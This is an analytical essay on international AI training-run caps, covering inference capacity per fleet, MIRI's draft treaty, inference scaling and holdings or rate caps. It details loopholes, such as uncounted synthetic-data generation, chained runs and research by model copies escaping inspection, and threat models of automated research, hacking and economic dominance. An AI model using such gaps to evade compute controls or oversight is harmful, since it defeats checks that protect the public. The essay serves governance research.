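# What Limits on AI Training Runs Leave Uncapped: Running Permitted Models at Scale

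## What a cap on training runs limits and what it leaves free

An international cap on AI training runs is a proposed agreement among states that nobody on their territory will train an AI model with more than a set amount of computation. The aim is to prevent the creation of models more dangerous than today's. But the chips used to train models can also run finished ones, and a state that fully complies with the cap can keep running the models it already has on as many chips as it can buy.

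People who design agreements to cap training runs disagree about how much it matters that states can still run permitted models at scale. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a regime under which states may keep running existing AI systems, on the grounds that these systems are not catastrophically dangerous. Others would limit the chips, or what states do with them. The dispute is mostly about states because a state owns or hosts the chips and can exempt itself from its own domestic rules.

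### Training, inference and the units

Training is the computation that creates or alters a model, and inference is the computation that runs a finished model to produce output. A language model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. *AI inference*, a glossary entry by the chip-analysis firm SemiAnalysis, explains that training changes the weights while inference uses them. During inference, the model reads a prompt and then writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

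According to Barnett, a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the processors that do most AI work) to train, but can then run on a cluster of only a few. This difference is a large part of why training a model is easier to detect under an agreement than running one.

The boundary between training and inference is less clear than the definitions suggest. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, divides the making of a model into pre-training, where it learns to predict text, and post-training, where developers refine it, often by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding the good attempts. The chips run inference during those attempts, but the results are used to change the model. Ord cites reports that xAI used roughly as much computation on this reinforcement learning as on pre-training for its model Grok 4, and that OpenAI may have trained its o3 model on the output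 of many runs of an earlier one, o1. If an agreement doesn't specify whether generating data with a finished model counts towards the cap when the data is used for training months later, states can leave part of a run's computation uncounted.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and total computation is measured in FLOP. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures speed. An H100-equivalent is a quantity of AI chips with the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that has become the industry's yardstick. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, meaning that it uses sixteen binary digits for each number. The research organisation Epoch AI, which publishes the most widely used counts of AI chips, uses 8-bit operations instead. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about twice the 16-bit figure. The choice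 of precision hardly affects the number of H100-equivalents in a fleet, since most chips speed up in similar proportion when the numbers get shorter, but it does affect a ceiling in FLOP/s, so an agreement would have to name the format.

### Four kinds of limit

| Limit | What it counts | What stays free |
|---|---|---|
| Run cap | Total FLOP in any single training run | The number of runs, and all inference |
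| Holdings cap | The total AI computing power a state may have, in H100-equivalents or FLOP/s | What the state does with the chips it may keep |
| Rate cap | The speed, in FLOP/s, at which one AI system may run | How many systems run side by side |
| Use rule | The kind of work that chips do, whatever their number | The size of the fleet, as long as the work is allowed |

Run caps have a partial precedent in domestic law. The EU AI Act attaches extra duties to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and a US executive order under President Biden, since rescinded, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26. These thresholds trigger paperwork and scrutiny, while a run cap uses the same measurement to ban runs above the limit.

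Ord's earlier essay, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), explains why inference fits badly into this scheme. A training threshold regulates dangerous objects, while a rule based on how much computation people use to run a model regulates uses of the object, which Ord considers a different and harder kind of rule. Barnett gives examples of use rules that could apply if dangerous models existed. Monitors could look for forbidden work, such as biological weapons development or AI research, or check that chips run only approved models. One kind of use rule, the allocation rule, would limit the share of a developer's computation that goes into making AI more capable.

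### A state with 100,000 H100-equivalents

A state with 100,000 H100-equivalents would have a large but not exceptional fleet. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative total at more than 15 million, so the state would have under 1% of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. By Epoch AI's figures, a data centre of roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents draws about 1.1 gigawatts, so the state's fleet would draw something like 160 megawatts.

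At 16-bit precision the fleet's peak speed is 10^20 FLOP/s, but chips never reach their peak in practice. If training reaches 40% of peak, a fairly ordinary assumption, the fleet trains at 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The time a run takes is its total FLOP divided by that speed.

| Size of run | Time on the whole fleet | Share of the fleet's year | Runs that fit in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | about 7 hours | 0.08% | about 1,260 |
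| 10^25 FLOP | about 3 days | 0.8% | about 126 |
| 10^26 FLOP | about 29 days | 8% | about 12 |

With the cap at 10^24 FLOP, the figure in one draft international agreement, the largest legal run occupies the state's fleet for roughly nine hours. The state can use the remaining 99.9% of the year to train a thousand more models of the same size, one after another or several at a time. The value of these runs is less obvious, since each stays under the cap, but they would allow the state to train specialised models and do a great deal of experimenting. An agreement would also need a rule for runs that start from the product of an earlier run, because otherwise a state could train a model past the cap through a series of legal runs.

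Raising the cap a hundredfold, to 10^26 FLOP, would still leave the chips free for eleven months of the year, because a run of that size takes one month.

The state also doesn't have to train anything. A permitted model is one that an agreement lets its parties run, either because someone trained it under the cap or because it existed before the agreement. Some existing models are open-weight, meaning their parameters are public and anyone with enough chips can run them. A state with no AI industry could download one and use its whole fleet of chips for inference the same day.

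### From chips to copies

How much work that would be depends on how many copies of the model the fleet can run. A copy here means one instance of the model working on one task at a given moment. Hundreds of copies share a single set of weights in the memory of one group of chips. The number of copies is the number of tokens the whole fleet produces per second divided by the number each copy produces per second. Calculating it takes three steps.

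Producing a token takes about 2 FLOP for each active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for a given token, which in many current models are only a fraction of the total. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model, has about 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. A model with 50 billion active parameters needs about 10^11 FLOP per token.

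Inference uses chips less efficiently than training does. At 10% effective utilisation, the fleet's 10^20 FLOP/s falls to 10^19 FLOP/s, which at 10^11 FLOP per token produces 100 million tokens per second.

Then the division by speed. If each copy writes 50 tokens per second, the fleet runs 2 million copies at once. In one line:

copies = (fleet FLOP/s × utilisation) ÷ (2 × active parameters × tokens per second per copy)

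The inputs are illustrative but fall within published ranges. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* assumed a utilisation of 5% to 30% and guessed that GPT-5 has between 50 billion and 300 billion active parameters. An input of 50 billion is at the bottom of that range. Spot checks in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that commercial services delivered between 30 and 60 tokens per second to each user in the spring of 2026. The same article estimates that Google served about 130 million output tokens per second across all its products. With these inputs, a state with under 1% of the world's AI chips would have a similar output, though Google's mix surely includes much smaller models.

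It is very uncertain how many human workers one running copy of a model is equivalent to. A copy that runs nonstop at 50 tokens per second produces about 4.3 million tokens a day. Epoch AI estimates that a person's thinking, at 380 words a minute over eight hours, comes to about 240,000 tokens, which would make one copy equivalent to eighteen people. But in tests by the evaluation organisation METR, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a human an hour. At that rate, a copy does between half a human working day and five working days of such tasks in 24 hours. Combining the two approaches, Epoch AI estimated that the 480,000 H100-equivalents it thought OpenAI used for inference in 2025 amounted to 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. Scaled down to the example state, the estimate is about 1.5 million, and it applies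 only to tasks the model can do.

### How far the number moves

The 2016-style practice of quoting one figure for a chip's speed works poorly for inference, because memory speed often limits it before arithmetic speed does.

To produce each token, the chips must load the model's weights from memory. The weights take up about 500 gigabytes for Kimi K2.6, and loading them takes the same time for one user as for eight hundred. The chips must also read the KV cache, which stores data on everything the copy of the model has seen so far and grows with the length of the context.

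Epoch AI modelled both costs for racks of 72 linked Nvidia GB200 chips and then fitted the model to 111 real test runs. With prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, a rack serving Kimi K2.6 produces about 400,000 output tokens per second. The example fleet amounts to roughly 550 such racks. Allowing for the larger model in the example, 50 billion active parameters against 32 billion, that makes about 140 million tokens per second, or 2.8 million copies. So the assumed 10% utilisation was, if anything, a little low for short prompts. (Epoch AI required only 35 tokens per second per user, and at 50 the total would drop somewhat.)

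Long contexts, however, sharply reduce output. Epoch AI estimates that all the Blackwell chips (Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 generation) sold by the end of 2025 would together produce 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts, 6 billion with 25,000-token prompts and 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. In the formula, this lowers utilisation from about 14% to 4% and then 0.4%. An agent that works for hours on a codebase or a network accumulates long contexts like these.

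The last of those figures is probably too pessimistic for agents. Epoch AI treated every request as new, so the chips process the whole prompt again each time. Real agents mostly return to text that the chips have already processed and stored. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) presents a benchmark of such work in which over 95% of the context comes from storage. Measurements of concurrent agents avoid this problem. NVIDIA reports results from a benchmark by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The benchmark replays recorded coding sessions, averaging about 27,000 tokens per request, and counts how many agents a system can serve at 30 tokens per second. On the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one GB300 chip served 57.5 agents and one older H200 served 1.4.

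An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, and a GB300 is roughly two and a half times as fast. A fleet of 100,000 H100-equivalents could therefore be 100,000 H200s or about 40,000 GB300s, and the GB300 fleet would run sixteen times as many agents as the H200 fleet.

| Assumptions for the fleet of 100,000 H100-equivalents | Copies at once |
|---|---|
| Illustrative inputs | 2 million |
| Illustrative inputs, but 300 billion active parameters | 330,000 |
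| Epoch AI's modelled output, 8,000-token prompts | 2.8 million |
| The same, 25,000-token prompts | 850,000 |
| The same, 128,000-token prompts | 70,000 |
| NVIDIA's agent figures, fleet of GB300s | 2.3 million |
| NVIDIA's agent figures, fleet of H200s | 140,000 |

NVIDIA benefits if the gap between its new and old chips looks large, and independent modelling finds a smaller gap than NVIDIA does. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, reports that Epoch AI's new index of inference performance gives a GB300 eight times the capacity of an H200 on agent work. It adds that when Epoch AI tested the index on the model Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted output. Either way, the number of model copies that a given count of H100-equivalents can run depends heavily on which chips make up that count.

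The amount of agent inference that a given amount of computing power can support is also rising. Li calculates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for agent inference grew 4.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. If a cap on a state's chip holdings were set in FLOP/s and stayed fixed for several years, the state could run more copies of a model each time it replaced its chips.

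A state that insisted on a very large model would have far fewer copies of it. On the same type of GB200 rack, NVIDIA's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, a page of benchmark results, lists 486,141 tokens per second for DeepSeek-R1 and 15,462 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters on every token. The two tests also use different prompts, so size accounts for only part of the thirtyfold difference. For the example, 100,000 to 3 million copies seems a fair range, with 2 million a reasonable figure for efficient models on recent chips.

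### Many copies or deeper thought

In October 2024, before the current chips were available, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, had already estimated that the cluster that trains a frontier model could then run "millions" of copies of it. Ord, who reports the estimate, considers the number of copies a key parameter for governance because it determines how much effect a new model can have on the day it is ready.

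Ord adds that the number of copies falls when each task takes more computation. Inference scaling means using more inference on each task to get better answers, for instance by letting a model reason at length before it replies. The fleet's output of tokens is fixed, so if each task needs a hundred times as many, the fleet can work on only a hundredth as many tasks, and the example state's 2 million copies become 20,000. Ord notes that one can equally picture 2 million copies that each take a hundred times as long, since the amount of work done per day is the same.

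A state can choose how much computation to give each task. Ord gives the example of a hard mathematics problem that gets 1,000 times the computation of an intuitive question. A larger training run can't offer this flexibility, because a bigger model uses more computation on every task. The same 100,000 H100-equivalents could handle routine work in bulk by day and a few thousand difficult problems at night. A run cap constrains neither use, and whether using more computation per problem can make up for the training that the cap forbids is a separate dispute.

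The gap matters because of three possible uses for all these copies. In automated research, copies would look for better ways to build AI, and Barnett warns that models capable of this could drive rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone, so that every legal training run would yield a stronger model. In cyber operations, a state could use copies to find and exploit software flaws in far more places at once than its human staff could. Economic dominance would come more slowly, as a state whose copies did the work of millions of people outgrew its rivals until they could no longer hold it to any agreement.

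## The view that a run cap is enough

The technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, has worked out a run cap in more detail than anyone else, and thinks that the cap can leave inference alone. Its researchers think that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would plausibly lead to human extinction if someone built it soon. In their view, the worst danger comes from models that nobody has trained yet. If no state trains one, the number of copies of today's models that each state runs matters much less, and states can keep using their chips.

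The view that a run cap is enough concerns one harm, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) aim to stop in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They expect a halt to help against misuse and geopolitical instability too, but their articles on training, chips and research contain no separate measure against a state that uses today's models to hack or outgrow its rivals.

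### What the draft agreement bans

The draft is a treaty text with commentary. The United States and China lead a coalition of states, each with a veto, and a Coalition Technical Body runs the inspections. The training rules measure a run by its total FLOP.

| Size of run | Rule above this size | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Declare the run and get approval | about a week | about 4 minutes |
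| 10^23 FLOP | No post-training | about 10 weeks | about 42 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | No training at all | about 2 years | about 7 hours |

(The times for 16 H100s follow MIRI's assumption of 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed. The last column uses the example state's 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s.)

Post-training here includes any further training of a model that is older than the agreement. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a state must hand over its code and give supervised access to its data, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve in writing, and developers may use only techniques from an approved list. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They suggest a cap of 10^24 FLOP because they don't expect models trained below it to be dangerous with current algorithms, and because it leaves a margin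 in case algorithms improve. The cap is slightly below what the near-frontier models of August 2025 needed, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The chip rules exist to make the training rules enforceable. Any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) must be kept in a monitored facility. With 16 H100s or fewer, a developer would need at least two years to reach the banned amount of training compute.

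The draft also bans some research on better training methods, on training across many small sites, and on better AI chips, because the computation needed to reach a given level of capability keeps falling. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of threefold a year. At that rate, in about two years a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce what takes 10^25 today. Barnett, one of the draft's main authors, gives a range of estimates from 3 to 60 times a year, and at the top of that range the same shift takes about seven months. "A run cap is enough" is therefore shorthand for MIRI's position that a run cap, monitored facilities and a research ban are enough together, with no limit on the amount of inference.

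### Whether the articles on chips limit inference

Article V requires states to gather their chips in declared facilities within 120 days and to update their register of chips every 90 days, but no state has a limit on how many chips it can hold.

Under Article VI, inspectors follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared facility, and a factory they can't monitor has to stop making AI chips. Sales between members have a presumption of approval. One paragraph lets the Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, limit how many AI chips the world produces in a year. The limit is meant to prevent breakout, in which a state leaves the agreement and builds superintelligence before others can stop it. It should leave room for replacing ageing chips and for "modest expansion".

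This is the closest the draft comes to limiting inference, but it falls short. It is optional, and both powers would have to agree to it. It applies to the world's yearly output, not to any state's stock. The draft also has no rule for dividing that output between states, so a rich state could buy a growing share.

Under Article VII, inspectors check what chips are doing to catch prohibited activities, such as large-scale training. Two of the article's powers could also reduce inference. If the Coalition Technical Body cannot verify what some chips are doing, their owner has to switch them off. The Body may also restrict the chips' FLOP/s, their memory bandwidth or the connections between them. The purpose of these restrictions is to distinguish permitted inference from prohibited training, not to cap the rate of inference. The commentary's main example is slow cabling, which cripples training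 but allows inference to continue.

The research ban in Article VIII may limit inference more than anything in Articles V to VII. It covers the design of more efficient AI chips and, according to the commentary, better inference algorithms. The world's capacity for agent inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, partly because newer chips run more agents at the same FLOP/s. A working research ban would slow that part of the growth.

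None of these articles limits the total inference a state may run. The example state with 100,000 H100-equivalents would declare its chips and admit inspectors, and could still run its 2 million copies all year. Scher and colleagues intend this. They treat continued use of AI chips as a reason for states to join. They considered destroying the chips or halting production, but didn't think the extra safety was clearly worth the lost benefits. One of their precedents is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons each but did not reduce the number of warheads. The START treaty of 1991 did that.

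### Preventing the model instead of policing its use

Barnett's argument for leaving inference alone starts from the fact that training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of GPUs, while running it takes only a few. Inspectors can find the large cluster, but if the only way to contain a dangerous model were to control everyone who might run it, they would have to find the small clusters too.

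Under the draft, groups of up to sixteen H100s need no monitoring, and even a group that small could hold one of the top open models. According to Barnett, the weights of those models come to around 1 terabyte, and sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory between them. By the arithmetic that gives the example state 2 million copies, those chips could run about 320 copies of an efficient model.

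A state also cannot undo the training of a dangerous model. Developers save checkpoints throughout training and spread the weights across many chips, so copies exist in many places before the run finishes. Barnett calls verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem because a state could delete every copy and have no way to prove it to its rivals. He concludes that it would be far less costly to avoid training dangerous models in the first place.

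But I think the best version of this view adds a point about scale that Barnett makes only in passing, when he discusses models that reason for longer.

If a harm takes a great deal of computation, a state can only cause it from large clusters, and those are already in monitored facilities. A state could hide the chips to run a few hundred copies of a model in a basement, but not 2 million. So the regime that enforces a run cap also puts inspectors in the buildings where mass inference happens, and its members could later add controls on inference without first finding the chips.

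Those controls would still be hard to add. Scher and colleagues write that it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work. They also warn that if models keep improving before states sign an agreement, checking what chips are being used for may become impossible.

### The models that would be legal from the first day

Barnett would permit running existing models only if they are not catastrophically dangerous. He counts a model as dangerous in this sense if it can cause catastrophic harm itself, if it can substantially help to build one that would, or if someone could modify it to do either. Once such a model exists, he writes, inference needs monitoring, and even small clusters able to run it would have to move into monitored facilities.

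Whether the condition holds depends on when states sign, because a run cap does not remove models that already exist. By Scher and colleagues' count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these are open-weight, and the team considers it infeasible to stop people from using them. The draft limits only their further training. When the agreement begins, the strongest legal models would therefore be stronger than anything a state could newly train under the cap with the same methods. The signing date would determine how capable the permitted models are, at least until better algorithms allow new models under the cap to match the existing ones.

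Scher and colleagues judged that the AIs of August 2025 didn't "obviously seem capable enough" for their inference to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. They thought their agreement would probably be enough if states adopted it soon. An agreement signed at the end of 2026 would also permit models from more than a year of further development, including the open-weight Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and any that the leading companies haven't released.

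In 2026, Barnett still describes existing systems as not catastrophically dangerous. In the same paper, he warns that companies are racing to automate AI research and that their models could soon become catastrophically dangerous. He also says that nobody knows how to measure whether a given system could set off dangerous AI development by itself. So the right to run existing models depends on a fact that no one can currently check. Barnett advises acting early under this kind of uncertainty. For the best models of late 2026, that would mean monitoring their inference from the start, at least in large facilities.

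Substantial help with building a more dangerous model is probably the part of his definition that a model would meet first. The evidence on automated research bears on whether current models give that much help, and the evidence on cyber operations bears on direct harm.

Modifying existing models is a further problem. The limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training rules out modification that takes a lot of compute, such as the post-training of xAI's Grok 4, which Ord puts at roughly 10^26 FLOP, a thousand times the limit. But *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) observes that the extra training a model needs to make use of more inference can take very little compute and still raise performance a good deal. A state could plausibly teach an old model to reason at length without breaking the limit. The draft's definition of a training run also leaves open whether several runs on the same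 model count together.

The draft's reviews also don't cover a model that a state already had and never retrained, because Article XIII lets the Coalition Technical Body evaluate only models that come out of declared training or post-training. The commentary does say that new prompting methods might make an old AI perform much better, and that the Body has reason to watch for this.

By the end of 2026, a run cap that leaves all inference unmonitored is hard to defend. The view that a cap is enough is easier to defend if states also check which models run in the large facilities, but such checks are already a rule on use.

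### Lifting a capped model with more inference

The best-known objection to run caps applies even if every old model is harmless. If more inference makes a model more capable, a state could train a model just under the cap and then use extra inference to match one trained with far more compute.

In Ord's worked example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, which happens to be the draft's threshold, might use 10,000 times more inference and perform like one trained with 10^27. He bases this estimate on work by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI, which suggests that ten times more inference on a task improves performance about as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training. Someone could use even more inference, such as 100,000 times more, on a few important tasks.

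In the March 2025 version of *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord wrote that scaling up inference in deployment would "derail" governance by training thresholds, but in the October revision he wrote that it "potentially" undermines the thresholds and that regulators needn't abandon them. Gains from extra inference often plateau after a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and getting past a plateau takes substantial research. Large models benefit from extra inference too, so the most capable systems will probably still be those with the most training.

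That last reason reassures a regulator deciding which models need the most scrutiny. It is less reassuring for a treaty, which must consider whether anything a state may legally run is dangerous. The large models that benefit from inference include those that predate the agreement, so a state would start scaling from models trained with 10^25 FLOP or more, rather than 10^24.

His evidence that plateaus are moving is suggestive at best. He notes that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times more computation than o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. But these are different models, so the comparison doesn't show that any one model can make good use of a 10,000-fold increase.

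*The Inference Gap*, a paper by Caparelli Piochi for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, calls the problem "threshold decoupling". Its main example is DeepSeek-R1, which took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because both are reasoning models that use a lot of inference, and R1's success may owe as much to efficient training as to long reasoning. R1 is also above MIRI's cap, though it falls below the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the EU law that the paper addresses.

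He makes a stronger point about agents. A single task can involve hundreds of calls to a model, each with long reasoning, and he writes that total inference can far exceed the computation that trained the model. One task is very unlikely to do this, since a task of a million tokens on the example model takes about 10^17 FLOP, a ten-millionth of a capped training run. But the example state's whole fleet uses 10^24 FLOP on inference every 28 hours, as much as a capped run, so its total inference exceeds the training computation almost immediately.

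The paper proposes that developers declare their maximum reasoning budget, test models for dangerous abilities at that maximum, and log the reasoning in high-risk uses. States could add such tests to Article XIII. The declarations would be harder to transfer because Caparelli Piochi relies on a provider that controls the infrastructure and reports to a regulator. A state running its own chips is both provider and regulator.

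### The exchange rate between training and inference

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested the objection on public benchmark results. He did the work on a MIRI fellowship with Barnett as his mentor, but he reports findings both for and against the run-cap view.

He took results from Artificial Analysis on four benchmarks, sorted them into eight bands by how many tokens each model wrote to complete the test, and averaged the ten best scores in each band. The gains from using more tokens flattened in every release period he looked at. Models with more training scored higher at any given number of tokens.

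To estimate the exchange rate between training and inference compute, he compared how many tokens models needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while those trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. He concludes that using one order of magnitude less training compute requires roughly 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute.

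The figures don't give that result. 1.6 million divided by 111,300 is 14.4, which is about 1.2 orders of magnitude. An exchange rate of 1.4 would mean a factor of 25. His appendix names this same GPQA comparison as the source of the 1.4, so it isn't an average over other tests. Perhaps the 14.4 turned into 1.4 somewhere, or perhaps he rounded the token counts after calculating. Either number is within the range of 1 to 2 that he cites from Villalobos and Atkinson, so his general conclusion survives, but the cost of evading the cap changes a lot when one compounds it:

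| Exchange rate | Extra inference to make a 10^24 model perform like a 10^27 one | Tasks the example state could work on at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (from his token counts) | about 3,000 times | about 670 |
| 1.33 (implied by Ord's example) | 10,000 times | 200 |
| 1.4 (as he reports it) | about 16,000 times | about 125 |

All three rows assume that the gains continue for three or four orders of magnitude, and the flattening curves suggest that they often won't.

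A comparison of two open-weight OpenAI models is closer to the situation under a cap. By the estimates Ruiloba Portilla uses, gpt-oss-20b took about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, which the draft would allow, and gpt-oss-120b took about 4.9 × 10^24, which it would ban. The larger model scored higher on every test. On SciCode, which tests scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much as the smaller one from each tenfold increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents on customer-service work, the smaller model gained more. The larger model tended to gain more than the smaller one on the harder tests. This supports the run cap, because extra inference seems to help a small model least on the problems where a state would most want to use it. The evidence is thin, because each slope is based on only two reasoning settings.

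His data have other limits, several of which he lists himself. The tests lean towards science and maths, and the training figures for most closed models are estimates. Each curve compares different models at different token counts, rather than following one model as it reasons for longer. Some flattening is inevitable on a test with a maximum score. The number of tokens at which scores peak has been rising on most of the benchmarks, so a plateau measured in 2026 may have moved by 2028.

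### Using inference to train the next model

Ruiloba Portilla thinks his data weaken the objection about deployed models. He doesn't think they answer Ord's other worry, that a state could use inference to make better training data.

In iterated distillation and amplification, a developer gives a model much more inference than usual so that it performs better, trains a new model to produce the same answers without the extra inference, and repeats the process with the new model. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved this way. It used thousands of calls to its own network to search for each move, and trained the network to predict the result of the search. After 72 hours of training, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

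Go has clear rules and a clear winner, and Ord says it is not at all clear that the method will work for language models. It might stall after a few rounds or need a larger model each round. But Ruiloba Portilla finds that developers are training smaller models on more data, which makes inference cheap, and that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of tests has been falling by a factor of about 73 a year (a median, with very wide variation). These trends are making good synthetic data cheaper to produce.

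The draft agreement only partly covers training data written by a finished model. Training the new model on that data counts as a training run, and above 10^22 FLOP it may use only approved techniques. The approval could come with rules on how developers generate data. But the draft defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters. Generating data beforehand with a finished model doesn't optimise any parameters, so the FLOP it uses arguably don't count towards the cap.

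Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a 10^24 FLOP run on a model with 50 billion active parameters uses about 3.3 trillion tokens. The example state's fleet can generate that many in about nine hours. If the state kept only one token in every hundred, it would still have a full training set in under six weeks. Over a year, it could use about 300 times the cap's computation to prepare data for a single legal run. It is unclear whether this would yield a much better model, but the run cap wouldn't stop a state from trying. Counting the computation used to prepare the data towards the cap would close this gap in the rules, but inspectors would then need to trace where the data came from.

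### What a plateau leaves open

If Ruiloba Portilla is right that each model has a capability ceiling that no amount of inference can raise, that would answer the worry that a capped model could become much more capable, but it would do little about the worry over running millions of copies.

His curves show how a model's score on a fixed set of questions changes as it uses more tokens. Once the curve is flat, a state gains nothing by using more tokens on those questions, so it would do better to use them on others. Models trained with 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70% on GPQA. The example fleet writes 100 million tokens a second, enough to run the whole test about sixty times. The plateau limits how hard a problem each copy can solve, but a state with a larger fleet can still solve more problems.

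Many copies can also work on the same problem. If one attempt has a 1% chance of success, then 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, and 500 attempts have a 99% chance. Ruiloba Portilla says his analysis doesn't capture repeated sampling and filtering. Repeated sampling only helps when someone can easily recognise a right answer, as with a program that either runs or doesn't. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so real attempts are not independent, and if the model has no chance of solving a problem, more attempts won't help. A run cap does the most good on problems that permitted models have no chance of solving. How much of AI research or hacking consists of such problems is an empirical question.

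Barnett's condition has the same problem. He defines danger as a property of a model, but a model might be harmless when run as a thousand copies and dangerous when run as 2 million. To apply the condition properly, evaluators would have to test a model at the scale a state could run it, and the tests Caparelli Piochi proposes go only up to the largest reasoning budget for a single call.

For MIRI's own aim, this matters most to the research ban. Scher and colleagues think states can enforce the ban because so few people can do the work. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical, and propose interviews, employment checks and embedded auditors. Barnett concedes that restrictions on human researchers would be "far less effective" if AI systems could do the research themselves. Interviews and employment records would not detect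 research done by copies of an AI system inside a declared facility, where inspectors are mainly looking for large training runs.

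## The view that total computing power must be capped

A holdings cap, which limits the total AI computing power a state may have, would restrict research by copies of a model even if inspectors never noticed the research. A state with fewer chips can run fewer copies, whatever they are working on.

### Why count chips

A holdings cap appeals mainly because inspectors can count chips without learning what anyone runs on them. People can copy software for almost nothing and send it across any border, but chips are physical and expensive. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2025) compares large amounts of computing power to enriched uranium, which is also scarce and very hard to make.

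There are also few suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory, and ASML alone builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. An agency with inspectors at those five companies would know about nearly every new frontier AI chip.

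A cap on total computing power also covers uses nobody foresaw, because it doesn't depend on a list of forbidden work. Whoever writes such a list has to guess what states will want copies of a model for in five or ten years. States would also have to reveal less under a cap, because inspectors could count the racks in a military data centre without seeing the work. This advantage is limited, since Barnett warns that states may refuse to include sensitive military sites even in chip tracking.

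An agreement that capped states' chip holdings would still need to cap training runs. At 40% of peak speed, a state needs about 79,000 H100-equivalents to finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in a year, but only 79 to finish one of 10^24. Without a limit on runs, any state with a useful number of chips could train models far above MIRI's threshold.

### Few people propose it

Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, sorted the enforcement measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. None of their categories is a ceiling on the chips each state may hold. Two of the eight proposals include caps on chip production. One is the draft by Scher and colleagues, where the power to cap production is optional, and the other is *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). Both proposals are meant to stop large training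 runs.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) caps each AI system separately, starting at 10^24 FLOP. "Global" in the title means that the cap applies everywhere, not that it limits the world's total computing power.

The campaign group ControlAI comes a little closer to this view. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour reject a ban on new data centres in the United States. They argue that companies would move abroad, or improve their algorithms and run stronger models in their existing data centres, and that a country that stopped alone would be disarming itself. For an international agreement, however, they suggest export controls on countries that build data centres "above a certain level", and sanctions or tariffs on countries that automate too much of their economy. They don't specify either level.

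A cap on total computing power that also applied to rivals would address the worry about disarmament and cover companies that moved to another member state, but it wouldn't address the point about algorithms.

Few people propose a holdings cap, I suspect because the groups that draft treaties mostly worry about superintelligence, which they expect to come from training. Limiting everyone's total computing power goes further than they need, and it would remove the benefit they offer states for joining. So the argument for a holdings cap is mainly a criticism of run caps, and someone would still have to write the rules.

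### A speed limit on one system

The detailed proposals that come closest to capping total computing power limit inference with a rate cap, which restricts how fast one AI system may run. Aguirre proposes a cap of 10^27 FLOP on training and one of 10^20 FLOP/s on running a system. *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Miotti and colleagues that ControlAI published, has the same training cap but a rate cap of 10^19 FLOP/s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison.

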